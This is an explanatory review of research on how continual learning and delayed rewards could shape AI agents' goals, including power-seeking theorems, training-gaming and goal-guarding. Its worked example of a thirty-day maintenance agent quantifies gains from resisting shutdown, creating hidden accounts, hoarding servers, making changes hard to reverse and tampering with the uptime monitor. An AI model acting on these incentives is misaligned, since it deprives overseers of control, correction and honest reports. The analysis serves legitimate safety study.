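Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that a frozen model is safer because developers can test it thoroughly. They reply that a frozen model gets worse as the world changes, so people have to intervene anyway. This is a good reason not to leave a model alone for years, but a weaker argument against retraining it periodically and testing each version. Stephanie Chan warns in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single model that stays the same.

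### How a model's goals could change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes three ways learning during deployment could change a model's motivations. It is part of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series by Rohan Subramani and colleagues. Their account is mostly argument, with few experiments.

**Uncontrolled generalization.** A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its job rewards. Subramani and colleagues compare this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative after years in sales. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Models trained on narrow bad behaviour sometimes start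 to misbehave elsewhere, so training of this kind can affect much more than the task.

Citing Hobbhahn and Meinke, Subramani and colleagues add that many jobs involve tasks lasting weeks, which might increase the pressure towards "consequentialist cognition", or choosing actions by reasoning about their results. This is plausible when the reward for hundreds of decisions depends on one result after three weeks, because planning then helps the agent get more reward. A three-week project creates much less of this pressure if a user rates each small edit within minutes. Even when the reward depends on one late result, the agent might become better at planning without acquiring longer-term goals.

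**Reflection that persists.** An agent may also revise its goals by thinking about them. In one form of this, which Richard Ngo (quoted in the series) calls "value systematization", an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians. Conflicts between goals, unfamiliar situations, or a developer's request to examine its values could prompt a model to reflect in this way. Subramani and colleagues report that several other researchers disagree with them about how likely this is.

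Until recently, the conclusions of such reflection were lost when the conversation ended, but an agent with a memory can keep them. Suppose a coding agent has to choose between finishing a feature today and making the code easier to maintain next year. If it decides that the long-term health of the codebase always comes first and saves this as a principle, it will start every later session with a goal that extends years ahead, even without any delayed reward.

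**Spread between instances.** Copies of a model that share memories or weight updates could pass goals to one another. This already happens indirectly. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuade users to post prompts that other people can use to recreate the personas. Copies with a shared memory wouldn't need the users' help.

Alex Mallen argues that far-sighted goals would have an advantage here, because an instance that wants influence in the distant future has a reason to write its values into the shared memory, while one that cares only about today's task does not. Such goals could therefore become common even if they are rare at first, much as population-based training spread cooperation among learners that were each trained to be myopic. Subramani and colleagues note that the three processes could reinforce one another. Training on the job might produce a vague tendency,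 reflection might turn it into a beyond-episode goal, and shared memory might spread it.

A toy experiment shows that copying can select for behaviour nobody intended as well as for useful adaptation. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, simulated small controllers that took turns steering a single body. A controller lasted longer when the body was near food, and when one expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. No controller received a reward. In one version, the population learned to push constantly backwards, which kept the body near the food without using its sensors. In another, Shkolnikov reversed the food sensors' signals. The population that was still adapting learned the new arrangement, while a frozen controller steered away from the food. These controllers are too simple to establish whether language models would acquire or spread goals this way.

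### Limits on how far a model can drift

Subramani and colleagues consider all of these risks much more severe if updates are unbounded and unreadable. An update is bounded if it can't take the model arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. Updates are readable if, for example, the agent stores its lessons as text, which developers can search for new goals, filter, and delete. Readable memory could even be an improvement on today's situation, because developers could see what an agent has retained as well as what it is doing now.

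They also recommend continued character training, which teaches a model to keep a stable set of traits and values. A developer who updates weights every day could include a little of this training before each release. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later part of the series, discusses research into character training that would be hard to override even by direct fine-tuning. The paper expresses cautious optimism, but such training remains a research aim. It is also unclear whether a method that teaches new skills quickly during deployment would correct values equally well.

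Steven Byrnes argues that an AI which invented whole new fields of science would have to change its weights, because it couldn't hold centuries of new knowledge in notes. He doubts that language models can do this at all. Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents whose updates are unlimited and unreadable. Companies might instead use such agents internally and release tested snapshots. But if these agents were much more capable, competition from openly available versions could push companies to release them too.

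An agent whose experience is all in text files can copy itself by starting a new agent with the same files, without stealing any weights. Limiting how far the weights can move also doesn't stop the agent from keeping a one-line goal in a notes file.

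## Convergent incentives under delayed reward: a maintenance agent paid after thirty days

An agent with almost any distant goal has some reason to stay in operation, keep its access and hold spare resources. Researchers call these incentives convergent because many different goals share them. A late reward can create them only if the agent can still do something useful before the reward arrives. The following example uses invented numbers to show when that happens.

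A company gives a software agent the job of keeping a web service running. On day 30, a monitoring program reports the service's uptime, the fraction of the month during which it worked, and the developer uses this number as the agent's only reward. An uptime of 0.95 means a day and a half of outages. The agent comes in three versions:

- Version A makes one change to the service on day 0 and is finished.
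- Version B returns every day to fix problems, and all its decisions share the reward.
- Version C works like B but maintains only one part of the service. Other instances of the same model maintain the other parts, and each earns the uptime of its own part.

In all three versions the incentivized episode, the span over which consequences can directly affect the update, lasts 30 days. What raises the reward differs a good deal:

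| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | No gain after day 0 | Up to 0.10 | Less, if another instance can take over |
| Keeping access | No gain after day 0 | Gain until day 30 | Gain, even at other instances' expense |
| Spare resources | Gain if the change puts them to use | Gain, with the choice of when to use them | Gain, even if another part needs them more |
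| Altering the uptime measurement | Gain, in one attempt | Gain on any day | Gain for its own part |

### Version A: protecting the change

If the developer switches Version A off on day 10, its change is already in place, so the expected uptime stays at 0.95. Version A would gain nothing by preventing the shutdown or by keeping a login it will never use again.

But the change itself has to stay in place for the month. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an engineer will undo it, and that undoing it would cut expected uptime by 0.10. If nobody could undo the change, Version A would earn 0.02 more on average. Training could therefore reward Version A for making its work hard to reverse, even though it has no reason to protect itself.

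Version A can benefit from spare resources or from changing how uptime is measured only through what it sets up on day 0. The reward doesn't include costs, so ordering ten backup servers raises the reward if they improve uptime at all. Changing the monitor to check the service once an hour instead of once a minute also raises the reward, because the monitor would then miss most short outages.

### Version B: staying until day 30

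Version B has more to lose. If the developer shuts it down on day 10, problems go unrepaired and the expected uptime falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Preventing a shutdown that would otherwise be certain is worth up to 0.10. More generally, an action that lowers the chance of shutdown from *p*₀ to *p*₁, at a cost of *c* in uptime, gains

$$0.10\,(p_0 - p_1) - c$$

Suppose Version B could reduce the chance from 20% to 10% by moving itself to a server that the engineers rarely check. That reduction would be worth 0.01, or 7.2 hours of uptime over the month. Training would favour the move if it took the service offline for five hours, but not for ten.

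The incentive weakens as day 30 approaches. If the loss of 0.10 is spread evenly over the last 20 days, each day without the agent accounts for 0.005 of it. Preventing a shutdown on day 20 is then worth 0.05, and preventing one on day 31 is worth nothing.

The incentive to prevent a shutdown also depends on what happens to the service afterward, since the reward is for uptime, whoever maintains it. If an engineer would take over and keep the expected uptime at 0.94, preventing the shutdown would be worth only 0.01. A developer can therefore weaken the incentive by arranging a good handover. The developer can also weaken it by giving the agent the reward it would probably have earned if it had carried on.

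Access works similarly. If Version B's login expires on day 15, a new one is worth 0.075. Asking an engineer for a renewal earns this amount as reliably as creating a hidden second account, as long as the engineer always agrees. If engineers sometimes refuse, the hidden account scores better.

Version B can also keep a spare server idle until it knows where the trouble is. If there is a 5% chance of a traffic surge that would reduce its reward by 0.06 without the spare server, keeping the server raises its expected reward by 0.003. The gain is small, but the reward includes no penalty for keeping a server idle.

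These incentives shape the policy only if the relevant situations come up in training. If nobody tries to shut Version B down during training, no run scores higher for preventing a shutdown. Logins and spare servers are useful on ordinary days, so training would reward the agent for keeping them. A model that can reason about why they are useful might apply the same reasoning the first time someone tries to shut it down.

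### The uptime measurement

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a much larger blackout.

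Loosening a threshold differs from falsifying a record because the grid really does have fewer outages at first. Version B could similarly increase uptime by removing a check that takes the service offline when customer data looks corrupted. The reported uptime would be accurate even though the service would be worse. A separate monitor that the agent can't edit would protect against false records but not against changes like these.

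The thirty-day wait helps only with damage that shows up within those thirty days. Removing the check lowers the reward if the corrupted data crashes the service on day 20, but not if the crash comes on day 45.

### Version C: a service shared with other instances

Suppose Version C maintains the payment system while another instance maintains the search page. If the other instance can partly cover for Version C after Version C is shut down, the payment system's uptime might fall only from 0.95 to 0.93. Preventing the shutdown is then worth 0.02 instead of 0.10.

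Suppose one spare server is left, which would add 0.01 to the payment system's uptime or 0.04 to the search page's. A joint reward would be higher if the search page got the server, but Version C's own reward is higher if it keeps it. The two instances run the same model, so an update based on either one's results changes both. But the update credits each action only with the reward of the instance that took it, so giving the server away still scores lower than keeping it.

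Protecting the other instance from shutdown increases Version C's reward only if a broken search page would also disrupt payments. Similarly, if the other instance has altered the monitor so that it overstates how well both parts work, reporting this reduces Version C's reward unless the developer rewards the report separately.

A developer could accidentally make the two instances rivals by putting them in the same GRPO group. Version C could then improve its relative score by making the search page fail.

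### Discounting and the value of open options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results about such incentives. It studies the best policies for many different reward functions in environments with a finite number of states. The paper calls an action power-seeking if it leaves the agent better able to achieve a wide range of goals. Shutdown puts the agent in a single state it can never leave, so relatively few reward functions make shutdown the best choice.

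A small example shows how discounting affects this. An agent can either shut down or walk along a corridor to nine rooms and stay for good in the one with the highest reward. Each state, including shutdown, pays a fixed reward at every step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. On average a corridor step pays 0.5 and the best of the nine rooms pays 0.9. If the corridor is *k* steps long, the room gets a share γᵏ of the total weight, and the probability that shutting down is the best choice works out as

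$$0.5 - 0.4\,\gamma^{k}$$

| Discount factor | Corridor of 1 step | Corridor of 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 10% | 11% |

An agent that looks one step ahead has no general reason to avoid shutdown here, because the first corridor step is as likely to give a low reward as shutdown is. With γ close to 1, shutdown is best only if its reward is higher than that of any of the nine rooms, which happens one time in ten. If the rooms are nearby, even a fairly short-sighted agent usually avoids shutdown. If they are 30 steps away, the agent needs a discount factor well above 0.9 to do so.

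Turner and colleagues' main result on shutdown covers the limiting case where the discount factor γ is 1 and only the long-run average reward counts. Their results that hold for every discount factor require strict symmetries, such as one choice offering a copy of everything another choice offers. Turner and colleagues assume optimal policies, which real training rarely produces, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

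In the maintenance example, discounting has less effect than these results might suggest. Version B's only reward arrives on day 30, so discounting shrinks the value of every option in the same proportion and doesn't change their ranking. With one step per day and γ at 0.9, the 0.10 at stake on day 10 shrinks to about 0.012. Discounting matters when part of the reward arrives earlier. Suppose the developer adds an immediate penalty of 0.02 for ignoring a shutdown instruction. With γ at 0.9, the penalty is larger than the gain from resisting, so the agent does better to comply. If γ is 0.99 instead, the gain is worth 0.082 and the agent does better to resist.

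### From rewards to learned goals

Turner and colleagues' theorems cover agents that optimize a given reward, but a trained agent may have learned some other goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to address this case. They consider all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and assume that the agent has learned one of them at random. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both among these goals.

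They then put the agent in an entirely new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never tested how the agent values the states it can reach from there, so swapping the rewards of two such states gives another goal that fits the training data equally well. For example, a goal that favours shutdown can have its reward for the shutdown state swapped with its reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly, so with a high enough discount factor the new goal favours carrying on.

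If *n* states allow such a swap, at least *n* goals favour carrying on for every one that favours shutdown. The discount factor determines which states count. For a state that takes *d* steps to reach and in which the agent can then remain, the condition is

$$\frac{\gamma^{\,d-1}}{1-\gamma} > 1$$

A state two steps away satisfies this if γ is above 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.82 for a state ten steps away, 0.92 for thirty steps, and 0.97 for a hundred. If these four states were the only candidates, two would qualify at a γ of 0.9, and the agent would avoid shutdown under at least two-thirds of the goals. At 0.99, all four would qualify, and the fraction would rise to at least four-fifths.

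Krakovna and Kramar state several strong assumptions. One is that rewards can't be negative. If every further day of operation brought a small loss, shutting down would end the losses and would be the best choice under many goals. The new situation must also be so different that the agent can't get back to any state it knew in training. The hardest assumption to accept is probably that the goal is chosen at random. One critic argued that this makes the result inapplicable to networks such as language models.

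The discount factor in this theorem is part of the goal the agent has learned, and a developer doesn't set it by choosing when to give the reward. Version A could be scored after 30 days and still learn a goal that concerns only the quality of its change, while an agent scored every minute could learn a goal that covers years.

### What these results leave out

Marklund and colleagues reach a pessimistic conclusion without using a discount factor at all. They prove that if a capable agent optimizes a fixed reward based only on outcomes, avoiding catastrophe requires the designer to supply at least a certain amount of information about what people want:

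$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{D}{p}$$

Here *p* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* increases as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If the safety threshold is 0.5 on the paper's scale, an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, and *p* is one in a billion, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. A developer could plausibly supply that much. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be millions or billions of terabytes, because they think describing even one safe outcome in full could take terabytes. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but the size of the problem depends on quantities nobody has measured.

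The proof also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy, and that learning about one outcome reveals little or nothing about most others. It doesn't establish whether the conclusion holds for systems that developers train for a while and then freeze, or for objectives they keep correcting. For the maintenance agent, the main lesson is that an uptime score gives it a reason to tamper whether the score arrives after a day or a month. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA would address this by leaving the later result out of the agent's reward.

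Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also doesn't show that it would take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that with γ near 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they offer no extended argument for this, and that resisting shutdown would lead to catastrophe only if agents considered disempowering humanity necessary to prevent shutdown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals but questions how much this fact alone can predict. It suggests that the fact would be more predictive where agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

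Version B illustrates the objection. Uptime can't exceed 1, so even control of every computer in the company could add only 0.05 to the agent's expected score. A perfect optimizer would still take that control if doing so had no downside, but any real chance of failing or causing an outage in the attempt could easily outweigh that gain.

### Whether the agent's goals stop at day 30

The calculations so far assume that the agent cares about nothing after day 30, but its goals may extend beyond that. Carlsmith considers a model trained on episodes that last a calendar month, and argues that training still gives it no direct reason to care about anything later, because no update can depend on what happens after the month ends. Training even penalizes longer-term goals when they lead the agent to give up reward within the month.

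Suppose that on day 28 Version B could replace an ageing database. The work would lower this month's uptime by 0.01, because the service would be offline for 7.2 hours, but raise next month's by 0.05. An agent that cares about the service's long-term health would do the work, score lower, and become less likely to do it again, unless it understood this and postponed the work to keep its goal. Carlsmith calls such behaviour training-gaming.

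The penalty applies only when the two goals conflict. On day 29, for example, Version B might leave itself a login for the following month. This doesn't reduce uptime, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. A longer-term goal that mostly leads to actions like this, that don't affect the reward, could survive training without any deception.

Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make longer-term goals more likely. His most concrete reason is that if pursuing distant goals takes many skills, beliefs and patterns of attention, a model trained on month-long episodes will already have many of them. It will be used to thinking about late consequences and better at predicting them. If it then starts to form a goal that extends past the month, less has to change before it can act on that goal. More speculatively, such training might also lead the model to think about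 later events in general, and new goals could form around those events.

He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes. He can't justify this, and appealing to simplicity doesn't obviously help, because "five minutes" is hardly a simpler idea than "a month".

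The first reason is plausible for Version B, which has to plan ahead every day. It is weaker for Version A, which might learn to make one robust type of change without reasoning about day 30. If Carlsmith is right about habits, the number of decisions that require planning should matter more than the length of the wait.

Even an agent whose goals stop at day 30 has much more opportunity to cause trouble than one whose goals stop after five minutes. Carlsmith points out that an agent seeking reward within a month has reason to join any attempt to take control of the reward process that would yield reward before the month ends. An agent with only five minutes could benefit only from a very quick attempt.

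A developer who wants a service to last three years may be unable to wait that long for results, and could instead judge each day's work by how much it seems likely to contribute. Carlsmith thinks this could carry its own risk, because such judgements are noisier than results. A reviewer looking at a day's work may be unable to tell whether an agent aims for a reliable service or one that nobody can replace. Agents with either goal could get good reviews, and the length of the episode would not limit either goal. Three years of real results would be more likely to show the difference between them.

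### Reward on this episode or on later ones

An agent might learn to pursue the reward itself. A 2026 analysis distinguishes two versions of this goal by how far it extends. An on-episode reward-seeker aims for a high score in its current episode, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker aims for high scores for a larger "self", such as all instances running on the same weights.

For Version B, the two agents would behave alike on day 10, when both would gain from preventing a shutdown. On day 31, the on-episode agent would have its score and nothing more to gain, but the other would still want the model to stay in use so that later instances could earn more. That agent would also have a reason to hide its faults from developers, since a withdrawn model earns nothing. The analysis therefore concludes that it is much more dangerous.

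Models might well start out with the broader motive. The texts they learn from usually refer to an AI by a single name, as if all its conversations belonged to one individual, and companies train a consistent character across instances. The evidence that models act on this motive is thin. In one case, a model deliberately weakened the instructions it had to write for detecting reward hacking, even though nobody was going to use the detector on that episode. But researchers had built this model to show reward hacking.

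Training works against the broader motive when episodes affect one another. For example, developers can use a separate episode to ask a model to confess how it did a task. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might hide a trick so that later instances can keep using it, which would lower its score for the confession. Training also discourages Version C from giving away its spare server, as it discouraged Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners from cooperating with their later selves.

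Version A never meets another instance, so its training might not penalize the broader motive. The motive could then survive because it doesn't affect the score. According to the analysis, most current training on tasks with checkable answers also keeps episodes separate, but its author expects this to change as models work together on shared code.

The motive could also survive if the model hides it. A model that recognized the pressure could keep its motive from changing by acting like an on-episode reward-seeker during training and accepting lower rewards for its other instances for now. The analysis calls this goal-guarding. It requires a consistent plan and an accurate understanding of the training process, though a reward-seeker already has to understand how developers score it. Models that guard their goals may also do better in safety tests, and could spread their motives to other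 instances through shared notes.

Several things make goal-guarding less likely to succeed. Reasoning about later episodes takes effort that earns no reward in the current one, and a model may wrongly conclude that training is over and reveal its goal. Opportunities to help other instances are frequent and easy to take, so a beyond-episode reward-seeker is more likely to reveal its goal than a model with some remote goal that it can't advance during training. Seeking reward beyond the episode is also so similar to seeking it within the episode that a small change to the weights might turn one motive into the other.

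Weighing these points, the author gives tentative probabilities for models deployed in the near future, on the assumption that the model is a reward-seeker of one of these kinds:

| Type of reward-seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, guards its goal | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, doesn't guard its goal | 20% |

These are personal judgements, conditional on a model being a reward-seeker, so they don't imply that 45% of future models will have beyond-episode motives. The author thinks the on-episode type is more likely mainly because near-future models will probably be poor at protecting their goals, have a changeable sense of self, and be trained in episodes that interact at least somewhat.

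With month-long episodes, many instances would work on the same systems at the same time, so training would have more chances to penalize instances that make sacrifices for one another. But the difference between the two types of agent would matter less, because an on-episode agent with weeks left to run has its own reasons to avoid shutdown and conceal mistakes.

The two categories don't cover every related motive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also considers models that want to be deployed, whatever reward they get. A delayed score also makes it less clear what counts as "the reward". Another Redwood Research essay discusses whether a reward-seeker would care about rewards calculated long after its work is over. Version A has only ever received rewards of this kind, while an agent trained on quick tests has never received one.

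Researchers might be able to tell some of these motives apart by giving a model contrasting beliefs, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes as a way to measure reward-seeking. A developer could adapt this idea by teaching one copy of Version B that the monitor reports on day 30 and another that it reports on day 60, then announcing a shutdown for day 40. If only the second copy resists, it is probably acting for the score. If both resist, they probably want something that continues after the score is reported.

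### Experiments on horizon and shutdown

No published experiment seems to have varied the training horizon and then measured whether agents avoid shutdown or gather resources. Each of the closest studies covers half of the question.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents to use websites with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. Those with the longest limit learned more slowly, because it was harder to tell which steps had helped, but did better on sites that required exploration. The comparison measures task success, so it provides little evidence about why an agent keeps going.

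*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares terminal agents trained with different horizons, the longest four times the shortest. Agents with the longest horizon were best at recovering from setbacks, but they also kept working on tasks that were already solved. On one text-editing task, the agent with the longest horizon succeeded in three of eight attempts and took 23 rounds on average, while the agent trained with half that horizon succeeded in five and took 13. On another task, the agent with the longest horizon often had a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting fault. A habit of checking and correcting would explain this persistence at a task without any wish to stay in operation.

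In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 76 tasks designed to draw out reasoning about evading shutdown, copying itself, deceiving people and similar behaviour. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. The versions came from three stages of training: imitation of example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

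| Version | Answers with such reasoning | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily increase this reasoning, and much of the early rise came before reinforcement learning started. Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing such answers and three started. Alparslan and colleagues report slightly different significance levels in their summary and main text, but all are below 0.05. The rate also fell in a larger model with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

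The exact rates are less reliable than the overall decline. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If the later versions reasoned for longer, the limit may have cut off some answers before they included anything the judge would count. And a model that writes about evading shutdown in a single answer may not try to evade it when it is able to.

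The study can't show what a thirty-day reward would do, because all versions came from one training process with quick, self-contained tasks. It suggests that researchers who compare horizons should test many versions throughout training, because a comparison at step 200 and one at the end would have led to opposite conclusions about the effect of reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have tried to train the incentive away. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agents could press buttons that made a run last longer. The reward encouraged them to choose at random among the available lengths and do as well as possible within whichever length they got. Cullen and colleagues consider the method promising for removing resistance to shutdown.

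A version of the maintenance agent trained this way would work hard to keep uptime high whether its run lasted 10 days or 30, but would not give up any uptime to get the longer run. It could still alter the monitor, since that raises the score whether the run is short or long. If it expected to stop on day 10, it would have the same reason as Version A to make its changes hard to undo.
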